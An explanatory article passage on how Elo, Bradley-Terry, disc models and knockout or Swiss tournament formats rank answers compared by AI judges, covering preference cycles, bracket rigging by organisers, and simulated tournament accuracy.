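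A tie also leaves the final choice open when only one answer can go to the user. BlitzRank lets any members of the tied tier fill the last places in its top ten, and suggests using the original search score if a strict order is needed. For best-of-n selection, a developer could choose the shortest or cheapest of the tied answers, or pick one at random. In the example, an answer picked at random from A, B and C, with equal odds, would lose to A slightly more than half the time, since A wins 70% of its matches against B, 35% against C and 50% against itself.

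## What do Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings do with cycles?

Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings give each candidate a single number, so they produce a ranking even when the judge's preferences form a cycle, and the ranking doesn't show the cycle. If every pair has met equally often, fitted ratings put the candidates in Borda order, which ranks them by overall win rate. If some pairs have met more often than others, the top candidate can depend on the schedule.

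### The formula and the 400-point scale

In the Bradley-Terry model, every candidate has a positive strength, written π. Candidate i beats candidate j with probability

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A candidate with strength 2 beats one with strength 1 two thirds of the time. Its odds of winning are 2 to 1, the ratio of the two strengths. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference, and Elo ratings are strengths on such a logarithmic scale. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

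P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

In Elo, a win rate of p corresponds to a rating lead of 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) points. The lead is 35 points for a win rate of 55%, 108 for 65%, 147 for 70% and 400 for 91%. Predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating doesn't change them.

### Updating ratings or fitting them

In chess, Elo ratings change after every game:

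new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is the win probability from the formula above. K sets the scale of the rating changes. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (Vadori and Savani, 2023) gives 16 and 32 as Elo's own values for K. With K = 32, the winner of a match between equals gains 16 points. A favourite with a 147-point lead gains 9.6 points for winning and drops 22.4 for losing.

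Ratings updated this way depend on the order of the games. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings and win ten games each. If A wins the first ten and B the last ten, B finishes about 130 points ahead. This makes sense in chess, where recent games are better evidence of a player's current strength. But an answer to a prompt doesn't improve between comparisons, so here the 130-point gap reflects only the order of the games. *FaST* reduced the problem by averaging over random orderings.

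The alternative is to collect all the results and find the ratings that make them most probable. The order of the games then has no effect. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this approach to Ernst Zermelo, who developed it for chess in 1928. Bradley and Terry rediscovered the model in 1952. With these ratings, each candidate's expected number of wins in the games it played equals its actual number of wins.

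Zermelo's method reaches that point by repetition. It starts with equal strengths and replaces each one with

πᵢ = (wins of i) / Σⱼ (mᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ))

where mᵢⱼ is the number of times i met j, then repeats until the strengths stop changing. The method always converges but can be slow, according to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026).

The best-fitting ratings are finite only if, however the candidates are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other, a condition that Ford stated in 1957. If an AI judge gives one verdict per pair and its verdicts contain no cycles, the top candidate has no losses, so raising its rating always improves the fit and the ratings grow without limit. With one verdict per pair, the ratings are finite only if some cycle passes through every candidate. Developers can avoid infinite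 ratings by adding a small penalty for extreme values.

### Why one number cannot express a cycle

Rating gaps are additive, so if A is 147 points above B and B is 35 above C, then A is 182 above C. The gaps from A to B, B to C, and C back to A must therefore sum to zero.

In the previous section's example, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 55% and C beats A 65%. These rates correspond to Elo leads of 147, 35 and 108 points. No three ratings can produce all three leads, because rating differences around a cycle must sum to zero and these sum to 290.

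Any Bradley-Terry model also implies that a cycle is equally likely in either direction. But if the judge compares each pair once, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.70 × 0.55 × 0.65, or 25%, while the chance of the opposite cycle is 0.30 × 0.45 × 0.35, or 5%.

Fitted ratings don't depend on a cycle's direction, because they use only each candidate's total wins and the number of times each pair met. Reversing all three verdicts in a three-candidate cycle still leaves every candidate with one win and one loss, so the ratings stay the same.

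### Agreement with Borda

In a balanced round-robin, where every pair meets equally often, fitted ratings rank candidates by total wins. If A is rated higher than B, the model predicts that A is more likely than B to beat any third candidate, and more likely than not to beat B. A's expected number of wins is therefore higher than B's. At the best fit, each candidate's expected wins equal its actual wins, so A also won more often.

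Fitted to A, B and C alone, the ratings put C 23 points above the average, A 12 above and B 35 below. They predict that C beats A 52% of the time, when the actual rate is 65%, and that C beats B 58% of the time, although B wins most of their matchups. Adding the weak candidate D moves B to the top, as it does under Borda.

The same reasoning applies to reward models, which are networks that developers train on comparisons to score answers and then use to train chatbots. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on the usual Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a network that can give any answer any score. Under those conditions, the ranking does not show whether the training data contained cycles, and the highest-scoring answer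 can depend on which weak answers were in the data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its own number. An option at or above 0.8 is equally likely to be worth twice its number or nothing, depending on a factor that is not in the reward model's input. Option 0.9 is worth more on average than option 0.79 but has a lower Borda score, 0.50 compared with 0.89. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores.

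They also trained reward models on real comparisons of chatbot answers, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested the models on pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer in 52% of pairs, the one trained only on harmlessness in 4%, and the one trained on both in 25%. When the model trained on both instead learned a range of scores for each answer and judged by the low end, the 25% fell to 13%. This experiment shows a drawback of mixing two criteria in one score, but it is weaker evidence for the Borda result than the simulation, because other ways of mixing them could have a similar drawback.

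### Wrong order without a cycle

Like Borda scores, fitted ratings can contradict the judge's preferences even when those preferences are transitive. Vadori and Savani give an example with four candidates, here called W, X, Y and Z. The last column shows each rating relative to the average.

| | Against W | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Total | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | – | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 2.27 | +151 |
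| X | 0.06 | – | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.12 | −73 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.47 | – | 0.81 | 1.68 | +33 |
| Z | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.19 | – | 0.93 | −111 |

Every pairwise preference fits the order W, X, Y, Z. But the ratings put Y 106 points above X and predict that Y beats X 65% of the time, when it wins 47%. X's frequent losses to W lower its rating, and Y's frequent wins over Z raise its rating.

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that even with only three candidates, Elo can deny the top rating to one that usually beats both of the others. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and C 55% of the time. In a balanced round-robin, B gets a higher rating than A if B beats C more than 65% of the time.

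Bertrand and colleagues call this a failure of Elo, which it clearly is if the ratings are supposed to predict who wins a given match. Elo is still a defensible way to choose the best candidate, for the same reasons that Borda is.

Vadori and Savani propose shrinking large winning margins before fitting the ratings, so that a 94% win counts for little more than a 60% win. With strong enough shrinking, the ratings always match a transitive order, and in the example they recover W, X, Y, Z. As the shrinking gets stronger, every win counts almost the same, so the method moves from Borda's rule towards Copeland's.

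### How the schedule changes the ranking

The agreement with Borda depends on a balanced schedule. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, studied what happens without one. They assume that each pair has a fixed win rate and a fixed chance of being the next to play. As long as the matches connect all the candidates, directly or through others, exactly one set of ratings makes the expected change from the next game zero. Elo ratings drift towards this set and then fluctuate around it. Fitting all the results at once would give the same set.

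The ratings therefore still settle when there is a cycle, but their final values can depend on which candidates play each other. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan prove that at least two schedules lead to different long-run ratings unless every pair's log-odds equal the difference between the two candidates' strengths. The proof uses schedules with just enough pairs to connect all the candidates. On such a schedule, the ratings fit every pair that plays, and the rating gap between any other two candidates is the sum of the gaps along the chain that connects them.

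With A, B and C, leaving out a different pair each time is enough to give each candidate a turn in first place:

| Pairs played | Resulting ratings | First place |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A leads B by 147, B leads C by 35 | A |
| B–C and C–A | B leads C by 35, C leads A by 108 | B |
| C–A and A–B | C leads A by 108, A leads B by 147 | C |

Under the first schedule, the ratings imply that A beats C 74% of the time, but C actually beats A 65% of the time. The fixed-baseline format uses the same three schedules, with B, C and A as the baseline in turn.

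Smaller imbalances can also change which candidate leads. C leads if all three pairs meet equally often, but A overtakes C if those two meet less than five sixths as often as the other pairs. For B to lead, the schedule must be much more uneven, with A and B meeting less than a sixth as often as the other pairs. Each candidate does better when it meets the opponent that usually beats it less often.

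The schedule can also affect ratings when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70% of the time. A is rated 147 Elo points above B if the only matches are A–B and B–C, but A and B get equal ratings if the only matches are A–C and B–C.

The theorem applies to schedules that stay fixed while the ratings change. Many tournaments use the current ratings to choose the next match. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan cite earlier work in which ratings did not always settle when matches were chosen this way. Google's AI co-scientist gives top-ranked hypotheses priority for matches, so its schedule depends on its ratings. Public leaderboards also sample some pairs more than others.

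### Separating the ranking from the cycle

A developer can measure how much of the judge's preferences the ratings leave out. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced a method, now known as HodgeRank, that splits a table of pairwise preferences into a part that ratings can express and a cyclic remainder. It uses least squares to find the ratings whose gaps come closest to the measured leads. The remainder is the difference between the measured leads and those gaps.

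With three candidates, the remainder on each pair is a third of the sum of the leads around the loop. That sum is 290 points, so the remainder is about 97 points. The figures below are rounded.

| Pair | Measured lead | Lead from ratings | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 147 | 51 | 97 |
| B over C | 35 | −62 | 97 |
| C over A | 108 | 11 | 97 |

The ratings put C first, then A, then B. They predict the wrong winner for a pair if the remainder favours the lower-rated output by more than the rating gap. This happens with B and C, where the ratings put C ahead by 62 points but the remainder favours B by 97. If the remainder had been under 62 points, C would usually have beaten B, and there would have been no cycle.

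Jiang and colleagues use the size of the remainder to judge how far to trust the ranking. If the remainder comes mostly from cycles of three candidates, they suggest that the order of close neighbours is unreliable, but the order of candidates far apart in the ranking may still be sound.

If some pairs have not met, four or more candidates can form a cycle even if no three of them do. Suppose the only results are that W beat X, X beat Y, Y beat Z and Z beat W. These results form a cycle, but no three candidates have all played one another. A count of cyclic triples would therefore miss the cycle, but the remainder would include it.

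Pokharel and colleagues chose Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient because it is easier to compute. They point out that it summarises the part of the remainder that comes from triples. The split also accounts for the strength of each preference, so it can reveal a poor fit even when there is no cycle.

Whether a remainder of a given size matters depends partly on the amount of data. With 100 comparisons per pair, the 290-point total around the loop has a standard error of about 63 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With ten comparisons per pair, the standard error is about 200 points, so chance could easily explain the total. But even 100 comparisons are too few to be confident that B, with its 55% win rate against C, would beat C more than half the time in the long run. A developer can therefore often rule out a single scale of strength with less data than it takes to confirm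 a cycle.

An overall measure can also hide a cycle among the best candidates. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan add 1 to the size of the cyclic part and 1 to the size of the rest, then divide the first by the second. They call preferences predominantly transitive if the result is below 1. For A, B and C the result is 1.43. Adding D, which loses to all three, lowers it to 0.89, so the preferences now count as predominantly transitive even though the cycle among A, B and C is as strong as before. For best-of-n selection, it is better to calculate the cyclic part among the leading candidates alone.

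### Models with more than one number

A model can represent a cycle if it gives each candidate two numbers, u and v, and sets the log-odds of i beating j to

uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ

Researchers call this a disc model, or a rank-two model because the resulting table has rank two. If v is 1 for every candidate, the expression becomes uᵢ − uⱼ, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Each candidate can be drawn as an arrow on a flat surface, and it usually beats candidates whose arrows lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. Bertrand and colleagues show that the preferences are transitive if all the arrows point into one half of the surface. If the arrows surround the centre, a single cycle runs through all the candidates.

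With three candidates, two numbers per candidate are always enough to reproduce the win rates. In the example, A can be (1, 0), B (0, 0.85) and C (−0.24, −0.62). These give log-odds of 0.85 for A over B, 0.20 for B over C and 0.62 for C over A, which match the win rates of 70%, 55% and 65%.

The blade-chest model of Chen and Joachims gives each candidate a blade for attack and a chest for defense. It computes the log-odds that i beats j by comparing i's blade against j's chest with j's blade against i's chest. Liu and colleagues note that its simplest form, with one number each for blade and chest, is the disc model. General preference models apply the same idea to reward models. The network gives each answer several numbers instead of one score, then combines two answers' numbers to predict which answer a judge would prefer.

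Adding more pairs of numbers improves the fit, and with enough pairs, a sum of disc models can reproduce any table of win rates between 0 and 1. Vadori and Savani compared several rating methods on data from nine games, including tic-tac-toe, poker and StarCraft II. Elo ratings correctly identified the favourite in 71% to 93% of pairings, depending on the game, and a sum of three disc models did so in 92% to 99%. These figures include the 90% of pairings that the researchers used to fit the models, so they overstate how well either method would predict new ones.

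The separate parts of such a model are hard to interpret. Vadori and Savani constructed a table of five candidates that contains no cycle but splits into two cyclic disc models. A cyclic part in the model is therefore not evidence that the judge's preferences contain a cycle.

Estimating more numbers also takes more data. For eight candidates, the Bradley-Terry model has seven numbers to estimate, the disc model has 13 and a full table of win rates has 28. Better predictions also don't determine which candidate to choose. Although a disc model reproduces the cycle among A, B and C perfectly, the developer still has to pick one of them.

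### CloseSort

CloseSort, the method from Liu and colleagues that the previous section introduced, turns a disc model into a ranking. Like Kemeny's rule weighted by log-odds, it looks for the most likely order, the one with the highest product of the rates at which each higher candidate beats each lower one. For a disc model, this takes only a few steps:

1. Draw each candidate as an arrow, using its two numbers as coordinates.
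2. Add one more arrow that brings the sum of all the arrows to zero.
3. Sort the arrows anticlockwise by angle.
4. Read off the candidates, starting just after the added arrow.

The arrows form a closed polygon when laid end to end. More likely orders give the polygon a larger area, and sorting the arrows by angle gives the largest possible area.

In the example, A points at 0°, B at 90° and C at 249°. The added arrow is (−0.76, −0.23), which points at 197°. Going counterclockwise from it, the arrows come in the order C, A, B, which is the ranking. The product of its win rates is 0.65 × 0.45 × 0.70 = 0.205. The second-best order, A, B, C, has a product of 0.135, so the best order is only about 1.5 times as likely. CloseSort calculates this gap without searching through the other orders.

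Real tables rarely fit a disc model exactly, so CloseSort usually starts from the closest one, which can remove the cycle. When D joins the example, the closest disc model accounts for 95% of the squared log-odds, mainly by matching B's 95% win rate against D, but it makes A a slight favourite over C. CloseSort then returns A, B, C, D, although the most likely order is C, A, B, D. For real judges in the Arena-Hard data, the closest disc model kept a cycle in only 103 of the 1,249 sets that had one.

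Liu and colleagues provide a test for this problem. It adds up the absolute errors in the disc model's log-odds across all pairs. If the total is smaller than the gap in log-likelihood between the disc model's best and second-best orders, CloseSort's answer is certain to be the most likely order for the original table. In the example with D, the errors total 1.13 and the gap is 0.006, so the order isn't guaranteed to be the most likely. It may still be right, but the developer would have to check it another way. For small sets, an exact search makes the approximation unnecessary.

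CloseSort also needs a result for every pair, so it can't be used for knockouts, Swiss tournaments or leaderboards with missing match-ups. Bradley-Terry ratings can handle those gaps because they assume that strength is a single number, but that assumption is wrong when there is a cycle.

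## How does the draw of a knockout decide the winner?

A knockout skips many pairs of candidates, which doesn't affect who wins if the judge's preferences are transitive. But if the preferences form a cycle, the placement of candidates in the bracket (the draw) can decide which member of the cycle wins.

### What every bracket guarantees

If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair, a Condorcet winner (a candidate that beats every other candidate) wins the knockout whatever the draw, because it never loses a match.

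If there is no Condorcet winner, the knockout winner still comes from the top cycle, the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. A member can lose only to another member, who then advances, so at least one member always remains and the last candidate left must belong to the group.

### Three draws, three winners

In the example from the previous sections, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 55% and C beats A 65%. Against D, A wins 70%, B 95% and C 60%. Four candidates allow three draws. The third column below shows who wins the knockout if the majority of a very large number of verdicts decides each match. The last four columns show each candidate's chance of winning if a single verdict decides each match.

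| First round | Final | Majority winner | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B, C–D | C beats A | C | 34.3% | 21.3% | 35.4% | 9.0% |
| A–C, B–D | B beats C | B | 24.5% | 43.9% | 29.7% | 1.8% |
| A–D, B–C | A beats B | A | 38.0% | 27.2% | 28.6% | 6.2% |
| Random draw | – | A, B or C, equally often | 32.3% | 30.8% | 31.2% | 5.7% |

The chances are calculated round by round. In the first draw, A must beat B and then either C, which reaches the final 60% of the time, or D, which reaches it the other 40%. A's chance of winning is therefore 0.70 × (0.60 × 0.35 + 0.40 × 0.70) = 0.343.

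If the majority verdict always decides a match, the candidate that meets D in the first round wins the tournament. It beats D easily, and the only candidate that could beat it loses the other first-round match. The draw matters less when a single verdict decides each match, but B's chance of winning the tournament still ranges from 21% to 44% depending on the draw. Repeating each comparison makes match results more reliable, which makes the draw matter more.

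With single verdicts and a random draw, A is the most likely winner, although Borda picks B and Kemeny picks C. B ranks first under Borda because it beats D 95% of the time, but in a knockout that helps only if B and D meet. A's chance of winning is only about one percentage point higher than C's, so the result is weak support for A.

### A winner that is worse on every criterion

The top cycle can contain poor candidates, and a knockout can select one. The following example adapts a construction from Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams (2015), in *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?* Three criteria rank eight answers, and the majority of criteria decides each match:

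| Criterion | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | P, Q, R1, R2, R3, R4, S1, S2 |
| Clarity | Q, R1, R2, R3, R4, S1, S2, P |
| Brevity | S1, S2, P, Q, R1, R2, R3, R4 |

R1 can win the knockout even though Q is better on all three criteria. Suppose the draw puts P against Q and S1 against S2 in one half, and the four R answers in the other. P beats Q, S1 beats S2 and then P, and R1 wins the other half. R1 then beats S1 in the final.

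Eight candidates can be arranged in 315 different draws. P wins in 210 of them, Q in 102 and R1 in three. A random draw would make R1 the winner only about 1% of the time, but someone who chose the draw could make R1 win every time.

### Choosing a bracket for a favourite

The tournament fixing problem is to determine, given the result of every possible match, whether there is a bracket that a chosen favourite would win. Researchers usually assume a balanced bracket, in which the number of candidates, n, is a power of two and everyone starts in the first round. The winner then needs log₂ n wins, so a candidate that beats fewer than three of its seven rivals can't win a bracket of eight.

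Beating enough rivals isn't always sufficient, because someone else must eliminate the candidates that would beat the favourite. Vassilevska Williams (2010), in *Fixing a Tournament*, proved that a winning bracket exists, and that a program can find it quickly, if the favourite meets any one of these conditions:

- It beats at least as many candidates as does each candidate that beats it. A Copeland winner always qualifies.
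- It belongs to the uncovered set, which means that for every candidate that beats it, it beats someone who beats that candidate. It must also beat at least n/2 candidates.
- Every candidate that beats it loses to at least log₂ n of the candidates it beats. The favourite itself may then need as few as log₂ n wins.

For the second condition, the organiser builds the bracket one round at a time. In each round, the organiser pairs the favourite with a candidate it beats. As many as possible of the rivals that would beat the favourite are paired with candidates that beat them and that the favourite can beat later. The remaining candidates play one another. After each round, the favourite still satisfies the condition among the candidates left, so the organiser can repeat the process.

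The threshold of n/2 cannot be lowered. Suppose that a favourite in a field of eight beats three candidates and loses to four dangerous rivals. One of the three, G, beats all four dangerous rivals, but the other two lose to all of them. Only G or another dangerous rival can then eliminate a dangerous rival. For the favourite to win, G and all four dangerous rivals would have to be in the part of the bracket that G wins before meeting the favourite, but that part has room for at most four candidates.

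Several of the voting rules discussed earlier pick candidates that can win some bracket. Kim and colleagues prove this for Copeland winners, for winners under the version of the Kemeny rule that counts verdicts without weighting them, and for winners under a version of the winner-stays-on rule that uses only who beats whom. A candidate in the top cycle, however, may be unable to win any balanced bracket. If eight candidates fit a ranking except that the last beats the first, all eight are in the top cycle, but the last beats only one candidate and would need three wins to take a balanced knockout.

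### How hard it is to rig a bracket

Vu, Altman and Shoham (2009) began the study of this kind of manipulation in *On the Complexity of Schedule Control Problems for Knockout Tournaments*. A candidate's chance of winning a given bracket is easy to compute, but they showed that finding the bracket that maximizes that chance is NP-hard, even if every match is either certain or a coin flip. No known method solves all large cases of an NP-hard problem efficiently.

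Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2018) proved in *Fixing balanced knockout and double elimination tournaments* that the problem is still hard when every result is certain, which had been an open question for several years. A knockout with n candidates has n!/2ⁿ⁻¹ possible draws, which is about 639 million for 16 candidates and more than 10¹⁷⁷ for the 128 players at Wimbledon.

This hardness doesn't protect a typical best-of-n selection. A computer can check all 315 draws of eight candidates almost instantly, and the fastest exact methods take time that grows roughly as 2ⁿ, which is manageable for 16. Many larger cases are easy too. Aziz and colleagues give an efficient method for verdicts that fit a ranking with only a few exceptions, as a fairly consistent judge's would. Their method also counts the draws that each candidate wins, so an evaluator could use it to report how much a result depended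 on the luck of the draw.

It is easy to check whether some draw lets a favourite win if the favourite is in no cycle, because it can then win only if no other output beats it. But *The Role of Degrees and Acyclic Neighborhoods* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is NP-hard in general even when deleting a single verdict would take the favourite out of every cycle.

Random errors by the judge also create opportunities for rigging. Suppose there is a true ranking and the judge reverses each pair with a fixed probability. Kim and colleagues prove that in a large enough field of n candidates, every candidate very probably has a bracket it would win if this error rate is at least 64 ln(n)/n. With 1,024 candidates, the result covers only error rates above 43%, and it doesn't apply to a choice among eight answers. In that case, if the judge errs on 10% of pairs, the worst answer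 has only a 2.6% chance of beating at least three others, the minimum it needs to win any bracket. An organiser who finds a cycle near the top of a short list can choose which of its members wins, but can rarely make the worst answer win.

### Setting the draw in an evaluation

To rig a bracket reliably, the organiser has to know the match results before making the draw. Vassilevska Williams points out that without this knowledge, the weakest candidate has a tiny chance of winning, whatever the bracket. With eight candidates and a 10% error rate, it must win three matches in a row with a 10% chance in each, so its chance of winning the tournament is one in a thousand.

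Sports organisers can only guess at future results, but an AI developer can have the judge compare every pair in advance. If the judge's settings allow little randomness, it will mostly repeat those verdicts in the official run. The developer could then rig the published bracket by choosing the matches, without falsifying any verdicts.

Someone could also get the same effect unintentionally by rerunning a knockout with new random draws and keeping a result that looks right. In the four-candidate example, if the majority preference decides every match, each member of the cycle has a one-in-three chance of winning each draw. Over three draws, the candidate that person favors has about a 70% chance of winning at least once.

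The simplest defence against a rigged draw is to choose the method of drawing the bracket before the first comparison, for example by committing to random numbers from a public source, and to report every run. A sceptical reader can also have the judge compare the winner with the candidates it never met. If the winner loses any of those comparisons, it was not a Condorcet winner, though the loss doesn't prove that anyone rigged the draw.

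Seeding rules limit an organiser's ability to manipulate the draw but don't reliably prevent it. In professional tennis, for example, the top two seeds can't meet before the final. *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* (Manurangsi and Suksompong, 2022) shows that such rules can stop even a very strong favourite from winning. If the favourite beats everyone except Z, only Y beats Z, and Y and Z are the top two seeds, then Z always reaches the final and the favourite can't win. Deciding whether a given candidate has a winning bracket remains NP-complete with seeds, but in large fields with random upsets, every candidate is still likely to have one.

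### Byes and seeding by score

A bye lets a candidate skip a round. Organisers need byes when the number of candidates isn't a power of two, and in a cycle they can be decisive. If only A, B and C enter, two of them play and the winner meets the third. The one with the bye always wins if the majority prevails, because the candidate that would beat it loses the first match. Single verdicts give a smaller but still large advantage:

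| Candidate | Chance of winning with the bye | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 54.3% | 24.5% |
| B | 46.3% | 16.5% |
| C | 59.0% | 29.3% |

Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Knockout LLM Assessment*, pair answers at random in each round of a knockout with AI judges. If the number of answers is odd, one gets a bye and advances without a match. With five answers, the one that skips the first round has a one-in-three chance of also skipping the second, and then needs only one win to finish first. Byes matter less in this method than they would in best-of-n selection, because an answer's final grade is the average of the scores it receives in its matches.

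According to Russell and Walsh's *Manipulating Tournaments in Cup and Round Robin Competitions* (2009), sports organisers usually give all the byes in the first round, so that the number of teams left after it is a power of two. With five answers, three would skip the first round and none could skip a later one. The byes normally go to the top-ranked teams, which is reasonable if the ranking is reliable but gives the favourites another advantage.

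A developer could also have the judge score each answer separately and use the scores to seed the bracket. Standard seeding pairs the top seed with the bottom seed, to keep the strongest candidates apart until the later rounds. In the four-candidate example, suppose the scores correctly place D last. Whichever of A, B and C has the highest score then meets D and, if the majority prevails, wins the knockout. The scores have broken the cycle, even though the final verdict appears to come from direct comparisons. That may be a sensible way to break it, but Landesberg found that separate scores often tie, and the winner could then depend on the order in which a program lists the tied candidates.

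### Double elimination

In a double-elimination tournament, a candidate goes out after two losses. Losers in the main bracket enter a second bracket, and the winners of the two brackets meet in a final. *Tournament design* (Devriesere, Csató and Goossens, 2024) describes a version in which the finalists play again if the winner of the main bracket loses the final.

A second chance helps a good candidate recover from one wrong verdict, but it doesn't necessarily resolve a cycle. Suppose the draw is A–B and C–D, and the majority always prevails. A beats B, C beats D, and C then beats A to win the main bracket. B, which would beat C, eliminates D in the second bracket but loses to A again. A goes on to the final and loses to C, so the winner is the same as in the ordinary knockout.

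With four candidates and fixed verdicts, double elimination always gives the same winner as a single knockout. The winner of the main bracket has already beaten two of its three rivals. The third can't reach the final, because it would have to beat the runner-up, which it has already lost to. The tournament uses six comparisons, as many as a full round-robin, but at least one of them repeats an earlier match. In the example, two are repeats, so the judge compares only four of the six pairs and never compares B with C.

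In larger fields, the second bracket can change the winner, because a candidate that loses to an opponent can still win the tournament if someone else eliminates that opponent. The organiser can still influence the result by choosing the draw. Aziz and colleagues prove that deciding whether any draw makes a chosen candidate win a double-elimination tournament is NP-complete, however the second bracket is arranged, but small fields are still easy to search.

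### A running champion

The simplest way to pick one answer from a list is to keep the best so far and compare it with each new answer in turn. This is the most unbalanced kind of knockout, which Devriesere and colleagues call a "caterpillar" after the shape of its bracket. In a list of n answers, the last needs only one win to be picked, while each of the first two needs n − 1. If the judge chose at random in every comparison, the first of eight answers would be picked in 1 of 128 runs on average, and the last in half of them.

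In a cycle of three, the last candidate to arrive has the same advantage as one with a bye. If the majority prevails in the four-candidate example, whichever of A, B and C arrives last wins, regardless of when D arrives.

In a running-champion format, any member of the top cycle can win if it arrives at the right time, even if it beats only one other candidate. An organiser can always list the candidates so that the chosen member comes first and each candidate beats the next. If they arrive in reverse order, every newcomer beats the current champion, and the chosen member arrives last and wins. This format therefore gives an organiser more power than a balanced bracket, in which a candidate needs at least log₂ n wins.

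If a program always shows the current champion first and the judge favours the first answer, this position bias helps answers that enter early and may outweigh the benefit of entering late. Even without position bias, the order of entry matters when the judge's preferences form a cycle.

The winner-stays-on rule looks similar, but its challengers keep coming back. No challenger is the last to arrive, so the starting order stops mattering in the long run.

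### Redrawing and repeating the bracket

Some sports make a new draw after every round. This makes rigging harder, because the organiser can't plan a favourite's whole path in advance, but it doesn't reduce the role of luck. In a balanced knockout, one random draw at the start already pairs the winners of each round at random, so each candidate's chance of winning is the same with or without random redraws.

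Repeating the whole knockout with fresh draws and choosing the candidate that wins most often protects better against unlikely results. In the example with eight answers, P wins two thirds of all draws and R1 wins about 1%, so even a few repetitions would almost always keep R1 from being selected.

Repeating the knockout helps much less when the cycle is evenly balanced. If the majority verdict decides each match in the four-candidate example, A, B and C each win a third of draws, and whichever leads after ten or 100 knockouts leads by luck. If a single verdict decides each match, A wins slightly more often in the long run, but its expected lead over C would reach two standard errors only after about 24,000 knockouts.

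A knockout with four candidates has three possible draws, and their first rounds together include all six pairs. A developer who has run each draw once therefore has full round-robin results and can check them for a cycle instead of counting knockout wins.

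## Which format finds the best candidate with a limited number of comparisons?

A tournament can pick the wrong winner even when one candidate is the best and the judge's underlying preferences contain no cycle, because single verdicts are unreliable. Each verdict also costs money, so the number of comparisons is limited. Sports researchers have simulated many ways of spending a fixed number of matches, and computer scientists have proved how many comparisons a reliable choice needs. Most of this work assumes that repeating a comparison gives independent evidence. That is reasonable for football, where a rematch can end differently, but an AI judge often makes the same mistake again.

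### Simulated sports tournaments

*The efficacy of tournament designs* (Sziklai, Biró and Csató, 2022) simulated tournaments among 32 players with a known order of strength. It used six sets of win probabilities and ran a million simulations for each. Three sets came from a formula in which the stronger player's advantage grows with the gap in rank, at a slow, medium or fast rate. The other three came from Elo ratings in chess, football and tennis.

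| Format | Matches |
|---|---|
| Knockout, with extra matches for the lower places | 80 |
| Swiss system | 16 per round |
| Groups, then knockouts | 112 or 176 |
| Two linked knockouts with different draws | 160 |
| Two rounds of groups, then knockouts | 208 |
| Knockout with three games per match | 240 |
| Round-robin | 496 |

The Swiss system was the most accurate format for its number of matches. When both formats used 80 matches, a five-round Swiss tournament misordered fewer pairs of players than a knockout in 56% of runs with the chess ratings, 67% with football and 71% with tennis. With the formula, it did so in 64% of runs when players were nearly equal, rising to 94% when they differed most. Sziklai and colleagues suggest that the Swiss system does well because it uses earlier results to choose the next matches but doesn't eliminate a player for one unexpected loss.

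The Swiss system's advantage was mostly in ranking the whole field. The knockout and the two linked knockouts were about as good at finding a strong winner. The result therefore supports using the Swiss system for a leaderboard more strongly than using it to choose one answer out of eight.

Playing three games per match tripled the number of games in the knockout but reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs by less than 8%. Two linked knockouts did better with fewer games because players faced new opponents. Seeding improved the results by up to 10% when the organisers knew the true order. When Sziklai and colleagues seeded players using ratings as unreliable as those in real chess tournaments, the gain was at most 3%.

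More matches don't always help. Csató (2019), in *A simulation comparison of tournament designs for the World Men's Handball Championships*, compared four formats that the championship had used for 24 teams, each with one or two group stages followed by a knockout stage, with a full round-robin. These are the results when the organisers seed the groups correctly:

| Format | Matches | Best team wins | Average true rank of winner |
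|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 4, then groups of 6 | 68 | 25% | 3.60 |
| Groups of 6, then knockout | 76 | 24% | 3.90 |
| Groups of 6, then groups of 4 | 80 | 24% | 3.90 |
| Groups of 6, then groups of 6 | 82 | 27% | 3.48 |
| Round-robin | 276 | 36% | 2.56 |

The format with the fewest matches came second among the four real designs. It eliminated half the teams after three matches each and used its remaining matches on the stronger teams. Even the round-robin usually failed to pick the best team, because that team beat the second-best only 54% of the time. But the average winner ranked between second and third, so the mistakes were usually small.

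Earlier studies reviewed by Devriesere and colleagues also found the single knockout the weakest format. David (1959), Glenn (1960) and Searls (1963) calculated exact winning probabilities for up to eight players and found that double or repeated knockouts picked the best player more often, especially with best-of-three matches. Appleton (1995) simulated eight and 16 players and found that the seeded double knockout and the double round-robin did best, while the Swiss system did poorly at identifying the best player. Sziklai and colleagues did not find the Swiss system weak with 32 players. They also found a smaller gain from three-game matches than Appleton had found with eight players.

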